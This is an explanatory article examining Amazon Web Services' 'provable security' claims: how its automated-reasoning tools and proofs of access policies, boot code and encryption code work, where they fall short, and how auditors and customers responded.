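# AWS "Provable Security": what Amazon's cloud business claims to have proved, and how the claims were received

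## What does AWS mean by "provable security", and what has it promised?

"Provable security" is the name that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives to security assurance that rests on automated reasoning, meaning software that searches for mathematical proofs that a system has a stated property. The property might be that no stranger can read a certain store of files, or that a piece of low-level code never writes outside its own memory. AWS has used the name since 2018, both for work on its own infrastructure and for tools that customers run on their accounts. (Cryptographers had the phrase long before Amazon did, and mean something else by it.)

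AWS rents out computing power, storage and networks over the internet, so its customers' data sits on machines they do not own. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* divides the job of protecting that data between the company and its customers. AWS looks after security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware, the network, and the software that splits one physical machine among many tenants. Customers look after security "in" the cloud, which covers whatever they put there and how they configure it. On Amazon S3 (Simple Storage Service), for instance, customers keep files in containers called buckets. AWS runs the machines and the storage software, while the customer decides who may open the bucket, usually by writing an access policy, a set of rules about who may do what to which resource.

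Customers got this wrong, sometimes badly. Fortune (2018) described two cases in November 2018, just after AWS released a new control for blocking public access. In October 2017, the consulting firm Accenture had left four buckets open to anyone, exposing more than 137 gigabytes of data, including 40,000 unencrypted passwords. In August 2018, a researcher found an open bucket belonging to Spyfone, which sells surveillance software to parents, with intimate data on thousands of monitored people. Under the shared responsibility model, these were the customers' mistakes. But a bank deciding whether to move its records to AWS may not care much who is responsible for a leak, and AWS came to use the open bucket as a stock example when arguing for proof.

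The people who made that case worked in AWS's Automated Reasoning Group. The computer scientist Byron Cook founded the group in 2015, after a pilot project in 2014. He had earlier helped build Terminator, a tool that found bugs in the small programs that drive keyboards, mice and video cards, according to an AWS profile of him. By October 2018 the group had more than 20 members, according to AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018).

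### What a proof about software is

Ordinary testing checks a system's results on some inputs, while a proof covers all of them. In a 2018 explainer, AWS used the example of whether x + y is always greater than x − y. Someone could test a thousand pairs of positive numbers without finding a failure. An SMT solver, a program that either proves a formula true for all values or returns a counterexample, quickly finds x = 5 and y = −1, where the left side is 4 and the right side is 6. If y is required to be positive, the solver proves the formula for every x and every positive y.

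To prove something about a cloud service, somebody first has to write a model, which is a mathematical description of the system, and a specification, which states exactly what is to be proved. The software then looks for a proof that the model satisfies the specification. Specialists call this process formal verification.

Even a flawless proof doesn't cover anything its specification omits, and it may not hold for the machine that is actually running if the model differs from that machine. Cook acknowledges the second problem in AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, a blog post from about ten years into the work. To the question of whether automated reasoning achieves perfection, he answers "No", because it depends on assumptions about the system's parts and surroundings. A model might, for example, assume that the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions)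 and the processor have no bugs.

### From conference talks to a label

AWS discussed its proofs publicly before it had a name for them. The catalogue for its 2016 re:Invent conference, in AWS's *32 Security and Compliance Sessions Now Live in the re:Invent 2016 Session* (2016), includes an advanced session on "Automated Formal Reasoning About AWS Systems". According to the abstract, theorem provers were finding proofs that "establish desired properties of key AWS components", and AWS reran the proofs whenever the software or network changed. The examples are safety properties of customers' private networks, the correctness of one message-authentication routine in s2n (AWS's software for encrypting internet connections), and the safety of an internal protocol called Sassy. The abstract doesn't use the phrase "provable security" or make any claim about AWS's security overall.

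By July 2018, AWS was also presenting provable security as a commercial advantage. Cook spoke that month at the Federated Logic Conference, a large academic meeting. High Scalability's *How do you explain the unreasonable effectiveness of cloud security?* has detailed notes on the talk, including the line "Provable cloud security is the new buzzword." According to the notes, customers were giving formal verification as a reason for moving to AWS, and proofs were speeding up the adoption of its services. Cook argued that 10% more testing impresses nobody, because tests always miss cases, whereas a proof means something to a buyer. That holds only if the proof covers every case, which Cook also stressed. If a company had to admit that it missed one, its proofs would lose their value as a selling point.

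The label appears within about three months, in an AWS security blog interview titled *Daniel Schwartz-Narbonne shares how automated reasoning is helping achieve the provable security*. The interview is about boot code, the first code that runs when a computer starts, and refers readers to an "AWS Provable Security page". The post is undated, but in the blog's archive it comes immediately before AWS's rebuttal of an early October 2018 Bloomberg BusinessWeek story about tampered server hardware. So the name and the webpage both existed by the start of that month.

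About six weeks later, Michael Tautschnig (2018) described work within AWS's "Provable Security initiative" in *Reasoning about Security of Amazon Web Services*, the abstract for a seminar at Oxford on 16 November. Tautschnig, who had worked on the boot-code proof, said the initiative's purpose was to "increase the security assurance" of the infrastructure and the applications on top of it. This is a claim of improvement, with no stated limit or guarantee.

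### Absolute, highest, higher

AWS was less restrained elsewhere that autumn. It published a podcast interview with Cook, which Supriya Anand introduced on the company blog in *AI tech named automated reasoning provides next-gen cloud security*. Anand defined provable security there as "the highest assurance of cloud security". In its description of the same episode on the podcast site, AWS offered only "higher levels of security assurance".

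AWS's boldest wording came in *Provable Security at AWS*, a talk Neha Rungta gave on 28 January 2019 at Enigma, a USENIX Association security conference. Rungta, who had come from NASA, was then a principal engineer in Cook's group. The talk's abstract begins with the detection of "entire classes of misconfigurations" that could expose data. It calls this provable security, which Rungta defines as "absolute assurance in security of the cloud and in the cloud". Taken literally, that is a promise without exceptions, covering both AWS's and the customer's sides of the shared responsibility line. Detecting entire classes of misconfigurations is useful, but it does not support that promise, because it does not necessarily catch every misconfiguration and data can be lost in many other ways.

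AWS again used mild wording in a podcast miniseries it started in 2019. Its *Provable security podcast*, which introduces an interview with the logician Moshe Vardi, describes the initiative as "a collection of technologies that provide higher security assurance".

In June 2019 Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, published an essay on the subject in All Things Distributed, *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*. He called provable security the "highest level of assurance possible", but applied this to "critical security characteristics of the cloud" and named two: access policies, and the exposure of rented virtual machines to the network. AWS has a reasoning tool for each, Zelkova for policies and Tiros for network paths. This promise is much narrower than Rungta's, and it is relative, since even the best available method can fail.

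Elsewhere in the essay, Vogels claims more loosely that the tools can "prove the absence of unintended configurations" and that turning a problem into logic lets one prove the answer "with mathematical certainty". The certainty applies to the logic, but whether a configuration is *unintended* depends on what the customer wanted, and a solver can't check that until somebody has written it down as a specification.

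The essay also advertised re:Inforce, AWS's first conference devoted to cloud security, held in Boston on 25 and 26 June 2019. Provable security featured prominently in the programme. Cook and Chad Woolf, AWS's vice president of security assurance, presented with Coalfire, one of the firms that assess AWS's security. Cook had a second session on the underlying logic, and Rungta spoke with the engineer Eric Brandwine about how the work began. AWS's *Re:Inforce 2019 wrap-up and session links* (2019) lists two of the talks on automated reasoning among the popular sessions, by video views.

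During the event Cook gave an interview to theCUBE, the video arm of a technology news site. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported him saying, "These tools really allow you to actually understand the entire system." He contrasted this with people who check a few things and call it success. In October, he attended a meeting of formal-methods specialists in Palo Alto. The organisers' notes, CPS-VO's *Formal Methods at Scale* (2019), list unsolved problems from Cook. The first is how to connect proofs about models to the actual code, and another is how to keep track of the assumptions a proof makes about its environment. Both affect how much of "the entire system" anyone had understood.

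On its main webpage on the subject in 2026, *Provable security*, AWS justifies the name in a single sentence, saying it stands for "higher assurance in the security of the cloud and in the cloud". Rungta's abstract contains almost the same sentence, with "absolute" instead of "higher".

AWS has kept using superlatives alongside "higher", so the record doesn't support reading its wording as a retreat from absolute in 2019, to highest possible, to higher. It was already using "higher" in 2018, before Rungta's talk. Another company page, AWS's *Learning*, captured on 10 December 2019, offers customers the "highest possible level of security assurance in the cloud", and the 2026 version, AWS's *Security Learning*, has the same sentence. AWS's current technical guidance, *AI/ML for security*, uses both "higher assurance" and "highest level of assurance possible" in one paragraph. AWS's *Provable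 Security Resources* still lists a recorded talk with "the highest level of assurance" in its title.

Only the word "absolute" differs from the rest. The near-identical sentences in Rungta's abstract and the webpage suggest that both were based on the same company boilerplate, but we don't know which adjective came first or whether anyone at AWS decided to change it. In any case, one engineer's conference abstract is weak evidence of company policy.

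The adjectives commit AWS to different things. A single failure would refute "absolute assurance", while only a better method would refute "highest possible". "Higher" is true if the proofs add anything to what AWS did before, and AWS doesn't name the baseline on the webpage. Cook names one in the later blog post, where he makes a claim that could be examined, that confidence is higher than "traditional software development and testing methods" can give.

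### How far the label stretches

The oldest uses of the label concern proofs about particular things. AWS's current definition, on its 2026 webpage, is much broader, covering tools, product features, "thought leadership" and the community of people who specialise in automated reasoning. It is hard to see what it would mean for thought leadership to have a proof behind it, as a tool can.

The products under the label also vary. Most of those on the main page use automated reasoning to analyse configurations. IAM Access Analyzer, for example, checks for ways outsiders could reach a customer's resources, and two network tools work out which paths a customer's settings allow. Amazon Verified Permissions, a service for managing what an application's users may do, is based on Cedar, a policy language that AWS calls "provably correct".

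Differential privacy, which is on the same page, has little in common with the other entries beyond a broad basis in mathematics. It is a technique for publishing statistics about a group of people while adding enough random noise that nobody can learn much about any one of them. Its theorems limit how much an answer can reveal about a person. Mathematicians proved them by hand for the technique in general, and no software searches a customer's settings for a proof. AWS's description of the product on that page calls it "mathematically backed" and doesn't mention automated reasoning.

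A second list, AWS's *Provable Security Features*, includes Amazon CodeGuru Reviewer, which finds bugs in source code during development. That is useful, but finding some bugs doesn't prove that none are left. *Using provable security to enhance IoT*, an AWS whitepaper on connected devices now kept for historical reference, describes provable security in yet another way, as investment in automated reasoning "to provide scalable assurance of secure software". The heading calls it "an industry differentiator", which describes its place in the market.

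AWS uses the term most broadly at the top of its Trust Center, the company's general page on security and compliance. The headline there is "Earning trust through provable security", and under it is "Designed to be the most secure cloud". AWS then introduces its certifications, privacy controls, service bulletins, incident reporting and legal agreements. All of these may give a customer reason to trust AWS, but hardly any are the sort of thing that can be proved.

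### One bucket, or the whole cloud

The label is so broad that it matters whether a given statement names a specific property. AWS's central claim about buckets does. According to the 2018 explainer and Vogels's essay, if the tool does not flag a bucket as public, *all* public requests to it are denied. This is a strong claim because it covers an unlimited number of possible requests, and a single anonymous request that got through to an unflagged bucket would refute it. It also fits the problem that Accenture and Spyfone had. On the 2026 webpage, AWS makes a related promise that S3 Block Public Access, a control introduced in November 2018, helps ensure that stored objects "never have public access, now or in the future".

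Even so, the proof covers only the property it checks. A bucket that is closed to the public can still be open to the wrong contractor, or to a thief with an employee's password. Under the shared responsibility model, customers are still responsible for their S3 permissions, and a warning helps only if they act on it.

The boot-code interview describes its result more broadly than the proof supports. The engineers proved memory safety, meaning that for every boot configuration, device configuration, boot source and program that the boot code might load next, the code never writes outside the memory it is entitled to use. This rules out a notorious family of attacks in which an oversized message overflows and overwrites trusted data, but it doesn't rule out boot code that stays within its memory and starts the wrong program. Yet the title calls the result "the provable security of AWS boot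 code", and the introduction compares a proof of memory safety to a check on the foundation of a house, after which one can build "without worry".

Cook's definition in the later blog post is narrower than most of the company's marketing. He writes that AWS can prove that its systems "adhere to specific security properties", and "We call this provable security." By that definition, "absolute assurance in security of the cloud" isn't a stronger version of the bucket claim, because nobody has specified, in a form that a solver could check, what it would mean for the whole of AWS to be secure.

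## What do the proofs establish, and what do they leave out?

The bucket claim does have a specification, and AWS worked through an example in the 2018 explainer. A customer wants to keep one user out of a bucket called test-bucket, and writes a rule that allows access to any "principal" (AWS's word for whoever makes a request) except that one. The rule keeps that user out, but it also lets in almost everyone else in the world, including people who haven't identified themselves.

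Zelkova turns the rule into a formula that is true exactly when the policy allows a request. Slightly shortened, AWS gives it as:

(Resource = test-bucket) ∧ (Principal ≠ 11112222333)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the number identifies the excluded user. Zelkova then checks whether the customer's policy, P2, amounts to public access by comparing it with a reference policy, P1, that lets anonymous users into a bucket. An SMT solver tries to prove P1 ⇒ P2, meaning that whenever P1 allows a request, P2 allows it too. If the proof succeeds, the customer's policy is at least as permissive as the public one, and AWS warns the customer.

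The proof succeeds here because every request that P1 allows is anonymous, so it does not come from user 11112222333, and P2 allows it too. If the customer had allowed only requests from the office's internet address, the solver would have returned an anonymous request from another address as a counterexample.

The customer's repair is an explicit "deny" statement. In 2018 Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, gave the general form for a policy with allow statements A and deny statements D:

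(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

A request gets through if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. A deny statement can therefore block one user without admitting anyone else.

AWS also has a simulator that lets customers test a policy against one request at a time. The solver instead leaves "Principal" as an unknown, as in algebra, and reasons about the conditions on it, so the result holds even for users who don't exist yet.

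Analyzing a policy's meaning also catches mistakes that a search for suspicious text would miss. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue, both meant to accept messages from a single source. They are identical except that one has the prefix "ForAllValues" on its condition. With the prefix, the condition also holds when a request names no source, so anyone can send a message by leaving the source out. Zelkova correctly marks the policy with the prefix as open to the world and the other as closed.

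### Does Zelkova know?

According to Backes and colleagues, Zelkova returns "unknown" when a policy contains something it can't handle or when the solvers run out of time. AWS's explainer nevertheless claimed that "other techniques guess and check, but Zelkova knows." Backes and colleagues ran Zelkova on a million randomly chosen policy questions and found that 99% took less than 160 milliseconds, but they don't report how many came back "unknown".

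When Zelkova gives an answer, the solver has proved something about a formula, but separate AWS software decides what happens to real requests. If the engineers who wrote the translation from policy to formula misunderstood a rule of the policy language, the solver could produce a valid proof about a policy that AWS doesn't enforce. The "ForAllValues" case suggests how easily a person could get such a rule wrong.

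The answer also depends on what "public" means. In the explainer, a policy that limits access by source address is not more permissive than the reference policy, so Zelkova reports that the bucket isn't public. That seems sensible if the allowed addresses belong to a single office. But the comparison, as AWS describes it there, would give the same result for a range covering half the internet, because the policy would still block requests from the other half that the reference policy allows.

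*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) describes a definition that handles this better. The analysis identifies the accounts, networks and users that a policy names as trusted, and classifies the policy as public if it gives access to anyone outside that small set. Internet addresses are still difficult to handle, because one short rule can cover an enormous number of them, and treating each address as a separate trusted party can make a policy look public. Someone has to decide how large a range a customer might reasonably trust, which can't be proved. So AWS's promise that "all public requests are denied" holds under AWS's definition of public, but an anonymous visitor on a permitted network may still be able to read the files.

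The result also depends on whether the tool has read the right settings. Trusted Advisor, an AWS service that checks accounts against recommended practice, and which AWS lists as a Zelkova user, reported some public buckets as safe because it could not read their settings. AWS fixed the flaw in June 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Trusted Advisor flaw allowed public S3 buckets to go unflagged*. No source shows that the proof itself was wrong, but the check should have returned "unknown" when it couldn't read the settings, instead of reporting no problem.

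AWS told customers in the explainer that they "no longer need to think about what questions to ask" about their policies. This is roughly true of standard questions that AWS has built in, such as public access, but not of questions particular to one organisation. Backes and colleagues give the example of a university that wants its computer science files to be readable only from its own private network. The administrators must decide on that rule and write it as a separate policy before Zelkova can check that the real policy allows nothing beyond it.

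IAM Access Analyzer reduces this work by reversing the order. According to *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, it first finds who has access, and the customer then indicates which access is intended. This is probably the right design for people who will never write a specification, but the proof cannot detect when a customer approves the wrong item.

### The small print of Access Analyzer

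AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, from the manual for its European Sovereign Cloud, has the fullest list of the service's limits (details can vary by region). When the service checks for outside access, it considers only certain conditions in a policy, mainly those that outsiders can't directly influence. This is cautious because a condition offers little protection if an outsider can satisfy it by wording a request differently.

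Access Analyzer can't inspect other companies' accounts. If it reports that account 111122223333 can reach a bucket, it can't determine which people or programs in that account could do so, or whether the account's own rules would stop them. It doesn't check logs for past use of the access. It also omits access by AWS's own services, which could matter to a customer who wants a complete list.

Findings can take up to 30 minutes to appear after a policy changes. After a change to a resource control policy, which sets limits across a whole organisation, they wait for the next periodic scan, which happens within 24 hours. A newly exposed bucket may therefore stay open for a while before its owner finds out, even if the proof is correct.

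In the rare cases where the service can't fully determine whether a policy lets an outsider in, AWS says it errs towards a false alarm to minimise false negatives. This is the better error for a security tool, but it means that some findings are not proved.

Tiros analyzes networks in much the way Zelkova analyzes policies. It can check, for example, whether any address on the internet can reach a particular database server. Conventional scanners send packets and see what gets through, whereas Tiros works out from the network's configuration which paths are allowed. In *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, AWS engineers describe encoding the network in several ways for different reasoning engines, including an SMT encoding. The analysis covers paths that a scan might miss, but it assumes that AWS's network behaves as configured, and it doesn't show whether the software at the end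 of a permitted path is safe.

### Proofs about AWS's own code

Zelkova and Tiros check settings that customers control. AWS has also proved properties of software that it is itself responsible for under the shared responsibility model, and those proofs rest on different assumptions. Cook's warning that a model may rest on the false assumption that compilers and processors are free of bugs applies to these proofs, though to some more than others.

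The proof for the boot code concerns memory safety. A tool called CBMC turns each line of the program into an equation describing how that line changes the computer's state. A solver then searches for any sequence of steps that ends in a forbidden write to memory. This code is unusually hard to test because it has no file system for recording results, and monitoring code may not fit on the chip.

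The main difficulty was the hardware, which can change memory while the boot code is running. AWS says its engineers modelled every effect the hardware could have on the code's memory, based on the specifications of the machines in its data centres. The proof covers C code running on that modelled hardware. A memory error could still occur if a chip departs from its specification or the compiler mistranslates the C.

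The authorization engine is the software that allows or denies each request to AWS, and it handles more than 1.2 billion requests a second. AWS engineers formally specified how the existing engine behaved, stated its principles for evaluating policies as theorems, and built a new engine that they proved equivalent to the old one. Cook writes that "no one noticed" after they deployed it. They then made it 50% faster, rerunning the proofs after every change.

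Customers would want equivalence here, since their policies have to keep working as before. But a faithful copy would also reproduce any unrecognised flaw in the old engine's rules. AWS doesn't list the theorems in Cook's post, or say whether Zelkova's formulas are based on the same specification. If they were, that would largely answer the worry about mistranslated policies.

The best documented proofs concern s2n, which encrypts connections using the TLS protocol. *Proving Amazon's s2n correct*, by the verification company Galois, describes the early work. It covered a random number generator and HMAC, a standard method of computing a tag from a message and a secret key so that the receiver can detect tampering. Galois wrote a mathematical specification of each and proved that AWS's C code was equivalent to it. *Formal Verification of Cryptographic Software at AWS* (Chapman, Petcher and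 colleagues, 2024) lists separate tools for other properties of s2n, including CBMC for memory safety.

None of this shows that the encryption is unbreakable. Galois' slides on similar work, *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* (2023), list "code implements algorithm" as verified and the algorithm's cryptographic security as not verified. Cryptographers usually use "provable security" to mean something closer to the second, a proof that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem assumed to be hard.

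### Timing attacks on s2n

A program can give the right answer and still leak secrets through the time it takes. In 2013 researchers published Lucky 13, an attack of this kind on TLS. An older form of TLS encryption pads each message to fill fixed-size blocks. An attacker who can intercept traffic alters a message and times the server's error reply. If the delay depends on the padding, the attacker can gradually work out secret text, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in.

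Amazon released s2n in June 2015, after three outside security evaluations and with protection against the Lucky 13 attack. Within days, Albrecht and Paterson had found that protection inadequate, as they report in *Lucky Microseconds*. The s2n code fed the same number of bytes to HMAC whatever the padding, but HMAC's underlying hash function works in 64-byte chunks, so equal numbers of bytes could still require different amounts of work. The software also paused randomly for up to ten seconds after an error, but the pauses were too coarse to hide the tiny difference in timing.

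In *s2n and Lucky 13*, AWS said that it had never used the affected versions in production, had corrected the problem that July, and considered the attack impractical. Its first correction contained another mistake, using an 8 where the calculation needed a 9, and several people who knew HMAC very well missed it. AWS was still verifying the HMAC code at the time, so the 2015 flaws show the limits of expert review more than those of proof.

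AWS also explains in the post why it did not copy the more thorough defence in OpenSSL, an older and much larger encryption library. This would have added almost 10% to s2n's code. The other reason, which looks unfortunate in hindsight, was that copying the defence would change how the program used HMAC and so "defeat much of the benefit" of verifying it.

By 2018 the HMAC code had passed formal verification, and s2n was protecting all traffic to Amazon S3. Ronen, Paterson and Shamir, in *Pseudo Constant Time Implementations of TLS Are Only Pseudo Secure*, reported two more timing weaknesses. One was in the verified HMAC code, which used a fixed value of 9 in evening out the timing. That was right for an older hash function, but SHA-384, which s2n also supported, needed 17. Verification missed the bug because the specification described HMAC's output, and the faulty calculation affected only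 dummy work done to fill time. The output was still correct, and so was the proof. Ronen and colleagues thought this bug alone was probably impractical to exploit because of the random pause.

Their other, more serious attack required a program running on the same processor as the victim, which is realistic in a cloud where customers share machines. By watching the processor's cache, a small store of recently used memory, the attacker could learn about the padding before the random pause began. The researchers demonstrated the leak with s2n's code on their own computer and didn't attack AWS's servers. AWS responded that it would stop preferring the old form of encryption and replace its decryption code for it with a fully constant-time version from BoringSSL, Google's encryption library.

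AWS has since described proofs about timing as well. Its SideTrail tool makes two copies of a program, runs both symbolically with different secrets, and checks whether their running times can differ by enough for an attacker to measure. The developer must specify which values are secret and how small a difference an attacker can detect. AWS says developers can use it to prove "that there are no timing side channels present in their code", but that claim is too broad. CRoCS MUNI, a research group at Masaryk University, describes SideTrail's model as suited to remote attackers who don't use the cache, so the model leaves out the more serious of the 2018 attacks.

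### Verified and unverified code in one library

s2n can take its basic cryptographic routines from AWS-LC, a general-purpose library that AWS also offers to other developers. AWS publishes a list of what it has verified there, and is frank about the limits. As of May 2024, the proofs covered "only a subset of algorithms", on certain processors. They assume that the library's basic memory functions work.

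Some of the gaps are in heavily used code. According to Ronen and colleagues, AES-GCM encryption protected more than 80% of TLS connections in 2018. AWS had verified it only for messages made up of whole 16-byte blocks, and without the optional extra data that AES-GCM can authenticate alongside a message. The phrase "every input" also needs qualifying. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, the paper on the earlier AWS-LC proofs, explains that they were run on fixed sizes of data, chosen to exercise every branch of the code. By May 2024 the list no longer gave that restriction for the SHA-2 hash functions, but it still did for AES key wrapping, a way of encrypting one key with another.

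These proofs rely less on the compiler than the boot-code proofs do, because many of them cover the output of a particular compiler, Clang, or hand-written machine-level code. AWS says the results carry over to another compiler if it produces equivalent code. The proofs also assume that the proof tools are correct. For AES-GCM, AWS notes that its main tool can't check one step of the inductive argument, so the proof assumes that step. Chapman and colleagues concede that a sceptic who asked "why should I trust your proof tool?" would have a "good point".

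In March 2026 AWS disclosed four flaws in AWS-LC. AWS (2026) announced three on 2 March. Two were in a function that checks digitally signed messages in the PKCS7 format, and they allowed someone to bypass checks on signatures or on the certificates behind them. The third was a timing leak in AES-CCM, an encryption method. On 19 March, AWS's *CVE-2026-4428* (2026) disclosed the fourth, an error that could let a revoked certificate pass as valid in applications that use one kind of revocation list. AWS has fixed all four in newer versions.

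None of the affected functions is on the May 2024 list of verified code. The flaws were therefore in code that nobody had claimed to prove, unless AWS extended its proofs to those functions in the following two years and still missed the errors. Even the usual kind of proof, which would show that AES-CCM gives the right output, would not have ruled out the timing leak. A developer who installs AWS-LC gets both verified and unverified code, and has to read the list to tell them apart.

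## How have auditors, customers and critics received the claims?

Many organisations can't use a software supplier without an up-to-date certificate from an outside auditor. For example, card companies require the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and the US government requires cloud providers to meet the FedRAMP standard. AWS therefore had a practical reason to want auditors to accept its proofs, and the auditors' response is a better test of the claims than a favourable reception at a conference.

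Before re:Invent in 2018, AWS published an interview with Chad Woolf, its head of security assurance. Woolf said that auditors traditionally look for "reasonable assurance" that no weak encryption keys are in use, because they can't evaluate all the code. He said a proof "might be used" to show that there is no weak key anywhere in the system. Woolf and Cook were due to present a session called "Automating Compliance Certification with Automated Mathematical Proof" with the chief executive of one of AWS's assessors. AWS didn't name the firm in the interview, but Coalfire joined them for a similar session at re:Inforce in June 2019.

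Vogels repeated the weak-key example almost word for word in the All Things Distributed essay, but changed "might be used" to "can be used". He still placed it among future plans. Both executives said AWS's auditors were "really excited" about the possibility.

Cook gave more detail that month in SiliconANGLE's *AWS leverages automated reasoning as its ‘secret weapon’ to enhance cloud security* (2019). He said that AWS required all stored data to be encrypted and used verification tools to show that its code complied. The tool's proof could go into a file for the auditor, who would replay it with a simple open-source program from a third party. "That becomes audit evidence," he said. The auditor therefore wouldn't have to trust AWS or its complicated solvers. But CPS-VO's notes on Cook's talk four months later list auditable proofs "for some tools" among the unsolved problems, so the method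 did not yet work with every tool.

### Seven services and one check

*Continuous Compliance*, a 2020 paper by Kellogg, Schäf and colleagues at AWS and the University of Washington, gives the fullest account of what happened next. It describes ordinary source-code audits, in which developers search their code for places that create encryption keys and send the auditor screenshots or links. The auditor reads a random sample. Between audits, usually six or twelve months apart, a code change can break a rule without anyone noticing.

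The team built tools to check Java code for five common rules:

- Encryption keys must be at least 256 bits long.
- Programs must not use unsafe cryptographic algorithms.
- Passwords and keys must not appear in the program text.
- Web requests must use HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP.
- Cloud data stores must not be readable by the whole world.

Java already refuses to compile a program that puts text where a number belongs, and the tools extend this check. The key-length tool adds finer categories, such as "a whole number that is at least 32". A verification engineer and a compliance officer first write down what each library function requires. For instance, a program that asks AWS's key service for a new key must request a length of at least 32 bytes (256 bits). The tool then analyzes each value in the program and issues a warning wherever it can't show that the requirement is met. So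 when it lacks information, it should raise a false alarm rather than miss a short key. Kellogg and colleagues thought this essential, because auditors would still have to read the code by hand if the tool might miss something.

External auditors accepted the key-length tool in place of a manual audit of key length for seven core AWS services. The tool ran on every code change to these services, and a warning blocked the release. Developers had to add only nine annotations to 107,628 lines of code. The tool gave three warnings in 1,426 runs, and developers quickly fixed all three.

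The tool also showed that, under the old method, four services had been giving auditors incomplete evidence because developers hadn't realised that some of their code was relevant. One auditor told the team that the tool "eliminates a lot of the trust" that auditors had to place in engineers. This is good evidence that the proofs improved on sampling, though it comes from a paper co-written by AWS staff, who don't name the auditor. The auditors also stood to gain, because the tool lowered their costs and let them advertise higher assurance than their competitors.

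The 68 million lines of code cited in the paper's abstract come from a different exercise. An AWS security team ran the algorithm check on 37,235 software packages, which made up the 68 million lines, and the key-length check on 254 packages with about 8.5 million lines. The first check found weak or outdated algorithms in 158 packages, with no false alarms. The second found 128-bit keys in 15 packages and raised one false alarm. AWS's compliance officers confirmed that none of the offending code was subject to audit. The auditors had accepted one check on seven services, so the abstract's figure does not describe the amount of code for which they accepted proofs.

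The tools did less well on other people's software. Across 654 open-source projects, they verified 24%, and in another 27% every violation they reported was real. About a quarter of the projects produced at least one false alarm, and in the remaining quarter the tools failed to run or ran out of time. Most of the false alarms came from the check for passwords and keys in source code.

Kellogg and colleagues also compared their tools with four bug-finders on a published set of test cases. Their tools caught every violation, while the best competitor caught 93%. But they also raised more false alarms, with only 78% of their warnings correct, against 86% for that competitor. Their 78% rose to 97% after the team relabelled the test cases to match compliance rules, which count an unsafe call as a violation even in code that never runs.

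The tools caught everything on one benchmark, but they could still miss problems elsewhere. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that the tools don't check code written outside Java, that a verified program may use unverified libraries, that some modes inherit gaps in Java's own type system, and that the tools may have bugs. The key-length check handles only four key-generation libraries, and even a 256-bit key gives no protection if somebody steals it. These results cover much less than Woolf's and Vogels's proof about "the entire system".

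The auditors also did not replay a proof, the procedure Cook had advertised. They trusted the tool itself, "in much the same way that they do not inspect the compiler". That may be reasonable for a short, public program that rarely changes.

### The payment-card audit

AWS came closer to Cook's version in its spring 2021 audit for PCI DSS. *Generating and Exploiting Automated Reasoning Proof Certificates* (Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), which Cook co-wrote, reports that solvers checked the rules on inbound and outbound network traffic, denial of access by default, network security, and the information that logs must record. For these requirements, the time spent collecting and auditing evidence fell by a factor of 10.8. The solvers also covered every case, whereas earlier audits had used samples.

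Barbosa and colleagues propose a scheme for such audits with three stages. First, the auditor and the company agree on a mathematical model of the system and a formal version of each rule. A solver then proves that the model obeys the rules and writes out its reasoning as a "proof certificate", a list of small steps that each apply a known rule of logic. Finally, an independent program checks the steps. Checking steps is much easier than finding them, so a checker may need only a few thousand lines of code, whereas a solver may have a few hundred thousand. A bug in the solver then matters much less, because a bad proof should fail the check.

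However, the certificate does not help with the first step. If the auditor agrees to a model that leaves out a network connection, the checker will still confirm the proof, even though it describes a network that differs from the real one. Auditors who are used to reading screenshots would need new skills to spot the omission.

Barbosa and colleagues say that the outside auditor, whom they don't name, widened its criteria for evidence to include the output of solvers that produce auditable proofs. They also call convincing auditors to accept such results a "remaining challenge". Both statements can be true if one auditor had agreed and others had not. *How I learned to stop worrying and start applying automated reasoning*, an abstract for a 2021 talk by Amrutesh and Cook, describes a "pilot initiative" on a subset of PCI DSS requirements, which was probably the same audit. That year, in *Formal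 Approaches to Certifying Compliance (FACC)*, Cook and Mike Dodds also invited people from industry, government and universities to a workshop on how formal methods could automate compliance.

Three years later, it was still unclear whether proofs would be accepted in cryptography. AWS's encryption library, AWS-LC, has a certificate under FIPS, the US government's standard for cryptographic software. In April 2024, Chapman and colleagues, specialists at AWS, wrote that proofs could make recertification noticeably faster, but only if regulators and testing laboratories were willing to give credit for them. They asked, "What incentive is there for test labs to accept and evaluate formal evidence?" They suggested a trial in which developers of a verified algorithm could present whatever formal evidence they chose, which suggests that laboratories were not yet routinely accepting proofs.

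In *Assessing the Real Power of Automated Controls*, Shnider (2025) complains that compliance is "still stuck in the manual assurance dark ages". Shnider runs the assessment business at Coalfire, which has a stake in the matter because it offers its own compliance automation platform. Coalfire also describes itself as an "advisor and/or assessor" to AWS, including for PCI DSS.

Shnider's conditions for relying on an automated test also apply to mathematical proof, though he doesn't discuss it. An assessor must know whether the test covered every relevant system, whether its rules match the standard, how recent the data is, and what happens when the test finds a problem. His example of a bad rule flags passwords shorter than eight characters when the standard requires twelve. A solver could prove that every password in a company passes the eight-character rule, and the company would still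 fail its audit.

### What customers said

Customers have praised the tools, mostly in promotional material. On its page for IAM Access Analyzer, AWS prints endorsements from three companies. USAA, the financial services group, comes closest to endorsing the idea of proof. Its security architect says that automated reasoning gives "a higher level of assurance" that permissions are as intended, which is also how AWS describes it. The other two companies don't mention proof. GoTo, a software company, says that custom policy checks cut some of its processing from days to minutes, and Attentive praises the visibility and the reduction in manual work.

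University College London, where Cook is a professor, collected other testimonials for a government exercise that assesses the effects of university research and helps decide funding. In UCL's *Automated Reasoning for Amazon Cloud Security*, a developer at the hedge fund Bridgewater says the firm uses Zelkova to check that its policies "do not allow data exfiltration, misconfigurations" and other unwanted behaviour. This is the most direct customer testimony about the proofs, but Zelkova can show only that a policy refuses the requests Bridgewater has described as unacceptable. It can't stop an employee with legitimate access from copying a file and taking it home.

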